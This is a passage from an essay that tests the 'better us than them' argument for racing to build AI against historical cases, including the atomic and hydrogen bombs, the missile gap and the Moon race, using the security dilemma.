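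Robert Jervis, who developed the idea, explains in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that bars on a house's windows alarm only burglars, but a state usually can't protect itself without alarming other states. Britain, for example, needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any other country's coast and cut off its trade. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* applies the idea to AI, where one side's reasonable precaution can look like aggression to the other.

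The security dilemma can turn an assurance game into a race, because a side that voices doubts about the other makes the other doubt too. Jervis adds that trusting a rival's present government isn't enough, because leaders change and can't bind their successors. He thinks the strongest influence is how much a side would lose if it held back and the other did not. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does, but one that would be destroyed has to act on the first ambiguous sign. Anyone who believes that the first superintelligence will decide everything expects this loss to be very large, so the belief makes restraint harder.

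Jervis found a small example of the reasoning in a British army memorandum of 1903 about Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built a railway there and Russia didn't, Britain would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both did, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted its money, but it would be no less safe. The memorandum therefore recommended that Britain build. Jervis points out that it omitted the possibility that neither country would build, which would have kept Britain just as safe and saved the money.

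People who say that a technology is coming anyway also compare only building it first with letting the rival build it first. They leave out the case in which both sides hold back. That case may be unattainable, but somebody has to examine it before ruling it out.

### How one side's effort speeds up the other's

The most direct way racing can create a rival is by alarming another government. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American satellite project. An alarmed government doesn't wait to find out whether the threat is as large as it looks, so a boast can have the same effect as a real advance. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles to discourage the United States, but it built more of its own.

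A success also proves that the technology can be built. Before then, a government may reasonably refuse to spend a fortune on it. In 1939 and 1940, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound, which a plane could carry, to 44 tons, which would have made the weapon impractical. A working example settles this kind of doubt for everyone who hears of it, even if the builder keeps the design secret.

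Rivals also learn from each other's published papers and through spies. American, Soviet and German physicists all published important results on nuclear fission in journals that the others could read, and Soviet spying probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two. A country that races to stay ahead may therefore speed up its rival's work as well as its own.

Publishing everything could weaken the wish to race. In Gan's model, if every company published its findings about AI capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that was best for them as a group. Gan concedes that real companies publish late, keep some work private and can't stop foreign rivals from reading what they release. If only one side published, the other would benefit and still have a reason to race.

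Finally, a race draws in money and people. The United States spent more than 4% of its federal budget on NASA from 1964 to 1966. Spending on this scale trains engineers and creates suppliers, some of whom may later work for a competitor or start one. It also creates groups with an interest in continuing the race. Jervis notes that when a military-industrial complex values weapons for their own sake, even states content with the existing balance find it hard to cooperate.

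Alarm and money mostly make a rival more willing to build, while proof that the technology works and borrowed knowledge make it more able to. Holding back prevents all of these effects, but secrecy prevents only some. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and Emery-Xu and colleagues credit the secrecy with avoiding a race with its rivals. But a government that suspects a secret programme may overestimate its size, and the country running the programme can't easily prove that it has stopped.

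Because of these channels, a rival's present effort is a poor guide to what it would do if we held back, since some of that effort may be a response to our own. Someone who sees a rival racing today and concludes that it would certainly have raced anyway is setting r, the chance that the rival would build the technology if we didn't, too high.

### Right, mistaken or self-fulfilling

The difference between a rival that was already racing and one that we provoked gives a test for past and present uses of the argument:

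- A use of the argument was *right* if the rival was racing independently and being second would have been much worse.
- It was *mistaken* if the rival was not racing.
- It was *self-fulfilling* if the rival began to race, or sped up, because of us.

The argument can also fail when those who made it were right that the rival was racing but wrong that coming second would do much harm. The test is whether their beliefs were true, not whether they were reasonable at the time. A government can make a sensible decision on poor intelligence and still be mistaken.

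To show that a rival was racing independently, a historian would look for orders, budgets and minutes from before the rival knew about our programme. Intelligence files can show when it found out. For a company, the equivalents are board papers, hiring plans, orders for computer chips and internal emails, such as those made public in the lawsuit between Musk and Altman.

Showing that a rival was not racing is harder than showing that it was, because a search that finds no records of a programme may have looked in the wrong place. The best evidence is a recorded decision not to go ahead, or a staff and budget far too small to build the technology. Even that evidence can't establish what the rival would have decided a few years later under different leaders. A defender of the race can argue that it was insurance against the rival changing its mind, which is a fair reply if the race itself was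 unlikely to cause that change.

If our own work created the rival program we feared, the rival's spending should have jumped soon after it learned of that work, and its officials should have given our work as the reason in their own papers. A copied design would be further evidence. But officials who want money have good reason to mention a foreign threat whether or not they believe in it, so it helps to compare those papers with what the same officials were requesting before they heard of us.

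Whether being second would have been much worse will usually remain a judgement, because it didn't happen and archives can't provide direct evidence of it. Historians can study what the rival planned to do with the technology and how the winner behaved while it alone had the technology. If the rival caught up a few years later, they can also ask what the rival lost because of the delay.

Some rivals were already racing but sped up because of us, so the argument can be partly right and partly self-fulfilling, depending on how much they sped up. If our effort cut a rival's time to finish from ten years to nine, it did little to create the danger, but if it cut that time from thirty years to five, it created most of the urgency we were responding to.

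A case can also change class during the race. Suppose country A starts a programme because it correctly believes that country B has one. Two years later B gives up, but A doesn't notice, or notices and carries on because it has already built the factories. Even if the argument was right when A started, it is now mistaken. In the fifth year, country C learns what A has achieved and starts its own programme. A's leaders can now point to a real rival, and they may describe the whole effort as a response to it, although C would not be racing if A had stopped when B did.

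## Is a rival about to build it? The atomic and hydrogen bombs

The first premise is that a rival is able and willing to build the technology soon. The scientists who built the American atomic bomb wrongly believed this of Germany. In 1949 American officials believed the same of the Soviet Union and the hydrogen bomb. They were largely right, though it is much less clear that coming second would have hurt the United States.

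### What the first advocates knew

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in Berlin in December 1938. Each split releases energy and particles called neutrons, and the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard saw that the neutrons might split more atoms in a chain reaction. In the summer of 1939 he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, and Albert Einstein signed it on 2 August. They told Roosevelt that a chain reaction now seemed almost certain and that very powerful bombs were "conceivable", though perhaps too heavy to carry by air.

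Einstein and Szilard had learned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute where physicists were repeating American experiments on uranium. This suggested German interest in uranium but did not show that anyone there was designing a bomb. According to Alexander Sachs, the adviser who delivered the letter, Roosevelt understood the aim as making sure "the Nazis don't blow us up". Even so, the government's first grant for experiments was only $6,000. The full-scale American programme, the Manhattan Project, began in 1942, after British work had made a bomb look practical.

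Much of that British work grew out of the memorandum of March 1940, in which Frisch and Peierls reasoned that Germany might well be developing the bomb, since all the theory was already in print. They suggested watching German uranium mines and purchases, and finding out what had become of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented the best method of separating the explosive form of uranium from the ordinary kind. But they didn't expect such enquiries to settle much, because they believed a separation plant could be too small to attract attention.

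They were wrong about the plant, partly because they thought a pound of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. The American separation works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, included one of the largest buildings in the world and by the end of the war used close to 1% of the country's electricity (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, 2026). A similar German plant would have been hard to hide.

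Frisch and Peierls also thought it quite possible that nobody in Germany had thought of the idea yet. They asked for strict secrecy because a rumour "may set a German scientist thinking along the right lines". They saw that their own programme could create the rival they feared, though they were thinking only of Germany.

### What Germany was doing

Germany had an official project before the United States did. A group of physicists known as the Uranium Club formed in April 1939, and the army took over the work when war broke out in September. Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate, soon became the project's leading theorist. Its main goal was to build a reactor, which keeps a chain reaction going slowly enough to produce power.

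In December 1941, with the invasion of the Soviet Union going badly, the German authorities ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time for the war. The army reviewed the uranium project two months later. According to Popp and colleagues, the reviewers praised the prospect of an explosive made from plutonium, an element that reactors produce, but had no work on it to report. The army then handed the project back to the Reich Research Council.

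In June 1942 Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, and German physicists thought that a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and Hitler decided against a full-scale attempt, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). The physicists told Field Marshal Erhard Milch that America might have a bomb in 1944, but even this did not start a German race to build one. Germany spent roughly 10 million marks on nuclear research during the war and 200 times as much on the V-2 rocket.

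Historians still argue about what the German physicists were trying to do. Mark Walker, the leading authority, holds that the answer depends on what "try" means. In his view, the Nazi state never made the industrial effort, but the scientists did as much as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues reject his claim about the scientists. They argue that Germany had no failed bomb programme because nobody ever started one. No German physicist worked out how a bomb would function, which Frisch and Peierls had done in a few days. In 1945, British intelligence officers secretly recorded Heisenberg and nine colleagues, who were interned in England, as they heard the news of Hiroshima. The recordings showed that Heisenberg had not tried to calculate how much uranium a bomb needed.

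The Federation of American Scientists (1994) credits the German physicists with a quiet consensus to play down the bomb so that they would not have to build one for Hitler. Popp and colleagues treat such motives as speculation. A few writers suggest that Germany got further towards a bomb. An article in Physics World describes eyewitness accounts of a German test of a nuclear device, which may not have worked as intended, but Popp and colleagues consider devices of this kind physically impossible. Walker and his critics agree that Germany had no large-scale bomb programme, which is the point that matters most for the first premise.

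### Whether the fear was reasonable

Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb during the war. It might just have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a determined, well-organised project by about the middle of 1940, but by then it had beaten France and saw no need for a new weapon.

Nobody in London or Washington could have known this in 1940, and even a small chance of a German bomb was a good reason to start. The earlier calculation can be repeated with the same invented numbers and a 60% chance of being first, but with a Nazi monopoly of the bomb counted as equal to a disaster. If Germany would make its choice regardless of what the Allies did, which is roughly what happened, building is the better choice once the chance of a German programme exceeds about 13%. Without the fear of domination, the threshold was 87%. An adviser in 1940 could hardly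 have been confident that the chance was below 13%. The calculation does leave out every country except the two rivals, which later proved to be a serious omission.

The case weakened as evidence arrived. German physicists published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many of them by people a bomb project would have needed. Peierls studied the German journals for the British and concluded that there was "no crash program", only some atomic research in which Heisenberg was probably involved. He and Klaus Fuchs were similarly calm in a report they wrote in August 1942, the month the Manhattan Project formally began. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, where the Americans designed the bomb, wrote to a security officer about a German paper that suggested its authors were far behind. He warned that their ignorance might be a pretence.

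Popp and colleagues accept that no prudent intelligence officer would have treated open journals as proof. But they think the Americans probably never studied the German publications systematically, which is remarkable for a $2 billion project meant to beat German physicists. The Federation of American Scientists says that British scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but that their American colleagues did not accept the little they passed on. Preston (2017) puts the turning point much later, shortly before Germany surrendered, and blames fragmentary intelligence and fear of the worst case.

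The best evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team that followed the advancing armies to find out how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. In Paris, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot said he believed the Germans had made little progress. According to Big Think, the mission reached Strasbourg in November 1944, and its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read captured physicists' papers there. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. The capture of the German laboratories at the end of the war confirmed his conclusion.

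On the three-way test, the fear of a German bomb was mistaken, because Germany wasn't racing. It wasn't self-fulfilling, since the Germans seem to have had no idea how large the American effort was. It was also sensible for the first two or three years. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists similarly judges that American scientists were surely right to press for the bomb in 1942, given the intelligence they had, but that better intelligence might have made the project less necessary. Einstein held himself to a stricter standard, telling Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known that the Germans would not succeed.

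### After the German threat disappeared

If fear of Germany had been the only reason for the Manhattan Project, work should have slowed in the winter of 1944. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, is the only scientist well known for leaving over this. He had joined so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using a bomb.

Rotblat's doubts began earlier. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat vouched for the meaning of the remark but not the exact words. The Soviet Union was then an ally, and thousands of its people were dying every day on the Eastern Front.

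Rotblat also concluded that if a bomb was taking the Americans so long, with all their resources, the Germans would not build one first. He stayed anyway in case they found a shortcut, according to his own words in the biographical account *Joseph Rotblat*. When he learned near the end of 1944 that Germany had given up its project, he asked to leave. Security officers produced a dossier accusing him of planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union. He refuted it, but they still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

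Rotblat learned why others had stayed from conversations before and after he left. The most common reason was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to see whether the predictions were correct, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that the scientists in these three groups had a social conscience, but that they were a minority and most scientists were content to let other people decide what to do with their work. Japan had no serious bomb programme, so none of these reasons was a version of "better us than them".

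Other things besides curiosity and careers kept the project going. Popp and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, and argue that by then its cost and momentum put stopping out of the question. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) found that before Germany's defeat, virtually no scientist challenged the building of the bomb.

Szilard tried to stop the bomb's use. On 17 July 1945, the day after the first test explosion, he and dozens of colleagues, mostly in Chicago, signed a petition to President Truman. They wrote that they had feared an atomic attack on the United States, against which the only defence might have been to counterattack with the same weapon, and that Germany's defeat had removed this danger. They asked Truman not to use the bomb against Japan unless he had first published detailed terms of surrender and Japan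 had refused them. The petition did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima.

The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, argues that Szilard, who had drafted the letter of 1939, had been consistent, while the programme's aim had gradually changed from building a deterrent to building a first-strike weapon. The scientists had supplied the reason for starting the work, but they had no say in whether it should stop once that reason was gone.

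### How the Soviet Union entered the race

Some Soviet physicists wanted a bomb before they had heard of any foreign project. In February 1941 the physicist Viktor Maslov urged the government to begin a military nuclear programme (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*). Leading scientists in Moscow had already criticised the idea, and the government did not take it up.

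Stalin's government knew of the British research by September 1941, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). Another warning came from Georgy Flerov, a young physicist serving in the Red Army, who had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves. In 1942 he noticed that articles on nuclear fission had vanished from recent foreign journals. He inferred that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build one. By 1943 intelligence reports had confirmed his guess and the army had released him from the front, as Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* relates. In a passage that Ptak quotes, Igor Golovin, who worked in the Soviet programme, recalled that the lack of any American response to the discovery by Flerov and a colleague had helped convince the Soviets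 that America was developing the bomb.

So by not publishing their research, the scientists kept ideas from the Germans but revealed the project to the Soviets, who learned more from spies. Fuchs, who had helped Peierls judge how little the Germans were doing, passed detailed designs from Los Alamos to Moscow. Roosevelt knew by September 1943 that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. The Americans were therefore warned that they were helping a possible future rival more than a year before the German threat disappeared.

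The Soviet programme stayed small during the war, but within weeks of Hiroshima Stalin made it a crash programme under Lavrenty Beria, his security chief. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* reports that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, thought atomic bombs relatively unimportant for fighting a full-scale war, which suggests that they wanted one largely because the Americans had it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, in August 1949. Herbert York, a physicist who had run a weapons laboratory in the 1950s, calculates in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that this was four years and six weeks after the first American test. He notes that most American atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that it would take four or five years, but that nearly everyone in Washington reacted as if the test were a great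 surprise.

The Soviet bomb is thus a better example of a self-fulfilling danger than a German one. The Soviet effort grew after its leaders learned of the American work, expanded sharply after the United States used the bomb, and produced a copy of the American design. But the United States did not create the whole danger. Maslov's letter shows that Soviet physicists had the idea independently, and a great power on bad terms with the West would probably have returned to it eventually. The Manhattan Project made the Soviet bomb come earlier and gave Stalin a reason to fund it in a ruined country. Flerov was also right to fear that a foreign power was building the bomb.

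### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off fusion, the joining of light atoms, in a cheap fuel made from heavy hydrogen. Adding more fuel makes the explosion bigger, with no natural limit. American physicists began discussing this bomb, which they called the "Super", in early 1942, before anyone had built an atomic bomb. In the autumn of 1944, both Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, who had built the first reactor, recommended pursuing it after the war.

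In October 1945, Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb's most consistent advocate, gave Fermi a familiar reason to build it. If the bomb was possible, he wrote, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and all they could do was delay it by some years. Teller gave little weight to such a delay, which his opponents came to think might be very valuable.

Most other physicists changed their minds at least once. According to Galison and Bernstein, Fermi supported work on the hydrogen bomb during the war, opposed it in late 1945, supported it again by early 1947, and opposed it again in October 1949. By then, the Soviet atomic test had made a decision urgent. Advocates of a crash programme argued that the Soviet Union was bound to build the weapon eventually, so the United States would become a second-class power at best if it held back.

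The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, for an opinion. In its report of 30 October, the committee (General Advisory Committee, 1949) gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years, but no member present would endorse a high-priority effort to build it. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional promise never to build it. They feared that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and thought the world better off without a demonstration that it could work. To the objection that the Soviet Union might go ahead, they replied that an American programme would not deter it, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective in reprisal as a Super. They were therefore disputing the second premise, that being first brings a large advantage.

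Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a separate annex. They called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They argued that the pledge would not need inspectors, because instruments could probably detect a test from far away and America could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had. Galison and Bernstein add that Fermi reluctantly accepted that America would have to build the Super if the Soviets did. At a security hearing in 1954, he described his aim as trying to "outlaw the thing before it was born" (transcript in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002).

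Truman rejected the advice. On 31 January 1950 he announced that the United States would try to develop the hydrogen bomb, and nobody proposed the pledge to Stalin.

The Soviet Union was already working on a hydrogen bomb. In *Physics Today*, Goncharov dates an early Soviet proposal to use an atomic explosion for fusion to September 1945. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* reports that Fuchs's information was so detailed that Soviet leaders thought it proved the Americans were making an intensive effort, and they added a second team, which included the young physicist Andrei Sakharov. The American effort was a low priority at the time. Soviet leaders had mistaken a research project for a race, as the Allies had with Germany.

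York finds that both governments gave the hydrogen bomb high priority at about the same time, in late 1949 and early 1950. Truman's advisers were therefore right about the first premise. The committee had doubted that the Soviets could succeed within a decade, but they did so in six years. However, the Soviet effort had grown in response to exaggerated reports of American research, so the premise was already partly self-fulfilling before Truman made his decision.

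### What American restraint would have risked

For the argument to have been right about the hydrogen bomb, being second must also have been much worse. York tested this by imagining that the United States had followed the committee's advice while the Soviet Union ignored the American example. He assumed that America would have gone on improving its atomic bombs, as the committee wanted, and would have started a crash programme after the Soviet test of August 1953, a large bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion. He then estimated when each side would have tested a true hydrogen bomb:

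| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

In the worst case, the two countries would have finished within months of each other. York argues that this gap would have mattered little, because building a large stock of weapons after a successful test takes years and America had the greater capacity to produce them. America also had a 500-kiloton atomic bomb, more than thirty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. In the most probable case, the Soviet bomb would have come later than it did, because without the American explosion of 1952, Soviet physicists would not have learned from it that a much better design existed, or had its fallout to analyse.

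York's most probable case depends on how much the Soviets learned from American tests, and later Russian evidence makes it less certain. Goncharov accepts that espionage helped the early theoretical work but maintains that Soviet scientists came up with many of the important ideas independently. If so, the Soviets might have built their bomb when they did even without an American example. That outcome would be closer to York's worst case, though he considers even that case tolerable.

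Sakharov offered the best-informed objection to the hope that restraint would have been mutual. In his view, Soviet leaders would have seen an American refusal to build the weapon as either a clever trick or stupidity. EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov* quotes him as saying that their response in either case would have been to "avoid the trap and immediately take advantage of the enemy's stupidity". Sakharov had worked in the Soviet programme and later became a leading critic of his government, so he had little reason to flatter Teller's side. But he was still guessing what Stalin would have done, and he would not have been involved in the decision.

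Even if Sakharov was right, he and York do not contradict each other. Sakharov addressed the third premise, whether the Soviet Union would have gone on developing the hydrogen bomb if America had held back. York assumed that it would have, and asked how much America would have lost. By York's dates, America would have lost a three-year lead in a weapon whose use its atomic bombs could already deter.

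York also described a better possible outcome, in which both sides moved slowly enough to leave the decision to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin. He put the chance of this at much less than even, but thought the benefit large enough to justify a small risk. Fermi and Rabi's proposal would have made that risk easier to judge. Truman would have learned something about Soviet intentions if Stalin had refused the pledge, and American instruments could probably have detected a test if Stalin had agreed and then broken it. The 1963 test ban later relied on this kind of checking.

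## What does being first win? The missile gap and the Moon race

The second premise is that being first brings a large and lasting advantage. In the late 1950s the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in long-range missiles, though many Americans feared that the Soviets were about to take a large lead. In 1969 the United States also beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. Since it won both races, we can look at what advantage winning brought and how long that advantage lasted.

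### What Sputnik showed

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. On 4 October the same type of rocket put Sputnik into orbit. Americans now had good reason to think a Soviet warhead could reach them, and they had no defence against a missile in flight.

Sputnik did not show how many missiles the Soviet Union had, or whether the rocket that launched it was a practical weapon. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of CIA histories and documents, Bird and Bird call the rocket unwieldy and report that the Soviets deployed it at only one operational site. It needed a lot of ground equipment, and its supercooled fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. These drawbacks mattered much less for launching satellites.

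American analysts expected the Soviets to build the missile in large numbers anyway. They had recently forecast a fleet of 500 Soviet long-range bombers, which never appeared. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, Air Force intelligence essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number. An official estimate of November 1957 was that the Soviet Union would have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it hurried.

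The main worry was a surprise attack. American nuclear forces still consisted mostly of bombers, and analysts calculated that about 100 missiles could destroy nearly all the bombers' bases. Kennedy (1958), in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, accepted that the United States would still have enough weapons for the "virtual annihilation" of the Soviet Union, but doubted that enough would survive a first strike. He expected the worst years to be 1960 to 1964. Even on this view the Soviet lead would be temporary, so to get anything lasting from it, Soviet leaders would have had to attack the United States or frighten it into concessions before it protected its forces.

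### The forecasts and the count

In February 1960 the American intelligence agencies completed a joint forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers. The Air Force dissented from the later figures. Analysts eventually worked out the true numbers, which Bird and Bird set beside the forecasts:

| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
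| Joint forecast | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

By August 1960 the agencies disagreed even more. For mid-1963 the Army and Navy expected 200 launchers, the director of the CIA 400 and the Air Force 700. Even the lowest forecast was more than twice the true figure. In that estimate, the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, the agencies admitted that they could not positively identify any operational launching site outside the test range, so they had relied partly on what they thought Soviet planners would want.

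The first successful American spy satellite flew that same month and brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported in the spring of 1961 that Khrushchev's missile claims were a bluff. In September the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. The Air Force still estimated about 50.

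The American force was far larger. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, announced that the United States had 600 heavy bombers and many more medium bombers that could reach the Soviet Union by refuelling in the air. In the excerpts printed in Time's *Our Real Strength*, he added that the United States could hit back after a surprise attack at least as hard as the Soviets could hit first. It was also ahead in missiles. Even during the alarm, Time's *The Coming Missile Gap* had forecast about 72 American long-range missiles by mid-1961, 32 of them on submarines.

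### Who gained from the claim

The Air Force wanted more bombers and missiles, and a large Soviet force meant more targets to hit and more losses to plan for. Thomas Lanphier, a well-connected former colonel, worked for Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM. In 1958 he told Senator Stuart Symington that the Soviets had tested many more ICBMs than the six the CIA had counted. An investigation found nothing to support this and suggested that Lanphier's sources had included shorter-range missiles. Symington, who hoped to run for president, still took the charge to Eisenhower. Kennedy used the missile gap in his campaigns of 1958 and 1960. Eisenhower doubted there was a gap, but he could not explain why without revealing the U-2.

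Khrushchev also gained from it for a while. At a discussion recorded in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Tim Naftali said that Khrushchev had decided in late 1959 to spend less on the armed forces and more on consumers, and boasted to hide the resulting weakness. The boasts encouraged the United States to build more weapons, as one would expect from the security dilemma.

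So many people benefited from the claim that it deserves checking, but their motives do not settle whether it was true. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they had their own motive to give low numbers. Other analysts discounted their forecasts partly for this reason, but those forecasts turned out to be the most accurate.

### What the American lead won

When Kennedy took office in 1961, he tripled the rate of building Polaris missile submarines and doubled the country's capacity to produce Minuteman, a new ICBM. Gilpatric later told WGBH that by February or March he and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had concluded that the gap was in America's favour. The administration kept to its plan anyway. Kahan and Long (1972), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, report that McNamara explained the buildup as a "hedge" in case the Soviets built a large force later. In a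 secretly taped conversation, McNamara called the missile gap a myth that had done the nation great harm, and Kennedy joked that he had helped to spread it.

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had 5,100 deliverable nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had 300, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente*. If a lead in missiles and bombers could bring a lasting advantage, this one should have. It may well have helped Kennedy make Khrushchev remove his missiles from Cuba. People in both capitals believed for years that it had, according to Time's *One Quota That Was Overfulfilled*.

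But the lead that helped the United States win the confrontation probably also helped to cause it. Kahan and Long argue that Gilpatric's speech and the American build-up left Soviet leaders afraid of a first strike and of losing their standing as an equal power. Matching the American ICBMs would have been slow and very expensive, but the Soviet Union already had plenty of medium-range missiles that could reach the United States from Cuba. Khrushchev had other motives, including the defence of Cuba, but Kahan and Long consider the nuclear balance the main one.

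The Soviet Union built ICBMs steadily through the 1960s and had more than the United States by about 1970.

It is hard to say how much of the Soviet build-up was a response to the American one. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) disputes the common view that American programmes drive rivals to arm and that American restraint would stop them. Some evidence supports the institute. In September 1961 American analysts already believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable, and Soviet numbers kept rising after the American ICBM force levelled off in 1967. But in March 1963 analysts saw no sign that the Soviets were trying to match American numbers, though they thought the Soviets were far from willing to accept inferiority (the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63, March 22*). The Soviet Union would probably have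 built a substantial force anyway, but the American build-up and the humiliation over Cuba gave it reasons to build a bigger one sooner. American fears of a missile gap were mistaken in 1960, and the response to them probably helped produce the Soviet build-up that Americans had feared.

### Choosing a race that America could win

Kennedy was at first reluctant to hurry to the Moon. In early 1961 he turned down a faster and costlier programme and approved only a modest increase for large rockets, according to American Spacecraft's *The Soviet Challenge Renewed*. On 12 April the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Even then, estimates of more than $20 billion for a landing made Kennedy hesitate, according to American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*. A week later, as the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba was failing, he asked Vice President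 Lyndon Johnson to review the options.

In *Memorandum for Vice President*, Kennedy (1961) asked whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon or a landing on it, and whether any other programme "promises dramatic results in which we could win". He also asked about cost, rockets and whether people were working 24 hours a day, but not about what the country could do once it had won.

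NASA's deputy head, Hugh Dryden, saw no chance of the United States being first to launch a space laboratory for several people, because Soviet flights had already shown that the Soviet Union could launch one (Dryden, in *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator of the National Aeronautics and Space*). The Soviet head start mattered less for a Moon landing, which needed a far larger rocket than either country had. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun gave the United States "an excellent chance" of landing first (von Braun (1961), in *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States*). Johnson (1961), in *Evaluation of Space Program*, thought the country could do it by 1966 or 1967, and on 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to pay for a landing.

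Kennedy wanted to beat the rival and then looked for a suitable prize, whereas someone who says "better us than them" usually starts with a prize that the rival must not get. He was open about this in private. At a White House meeting on 21 November 1962, which he secretly recorded, he argued with James Webb, the head of NASA, who wanted to spread money across the whole space programme (JFK Library (2001)). Kennedy insisted that everything should be "tied in to getting onto the moon ahead of the Russians", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *JFK White House recordings*. He also said he was "not that interested in space", a remark quoted in context in Literary Hub's *The Political Drama That Almost Grounded Project Apollo*. He told Webb that without the contest the country should not be spending so much. The Apollo landing programme eventually cost about $25 billion.

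### How the Soviet Union joined the race

The Soviet government did not commit to landing a cosmonaut on the Moon until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech to Congress. Its chief rocket designer, Sergei Korolev, had been working towards a giant rocket, the N1, since before Apollo began, and he used the American programme to argue for more support. The Soviet effort started late, had too little money and suffered from feuds between designers. All four test launches of the N1 failed. The second destroyed its launch pad on 3 July 1969, less than three weeks before two Americans landed on the Moon. The government abandoned the rocket in the 1970s, and until the late 1980s Soviet officials denied that their country had ever been in the race.

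In 1961 the Soviet Union was winning the wider competition in space, but it had no crash programme for a Moon landing, so anyone who believed that the United States had to outrun one was mistaken. By late 1964 there was a Soviet landing programme, which the government had approved largely because of Apollo. Korolev might eventually have persuaded his government to attempt a landing even if Kennedy had stayed out.

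### The joint mission and the Outer Space Treaty

Kennedy also tried to end the race. When he met Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, he suggested going to the Moon together, but Khrushchev replied that disarmament had to come first. On 18 September 1963 Kennedy told Webb that he was worried about waning public support (JFK Library (2011)), and he feared that the programme had "lost its glamour" (Lindsay, *Newly Released Tape Shows John F. Kennedy Fretted Moon Program was Tough*). Two days later, at the United Nations, he proposed a joint expedition to the Moon.

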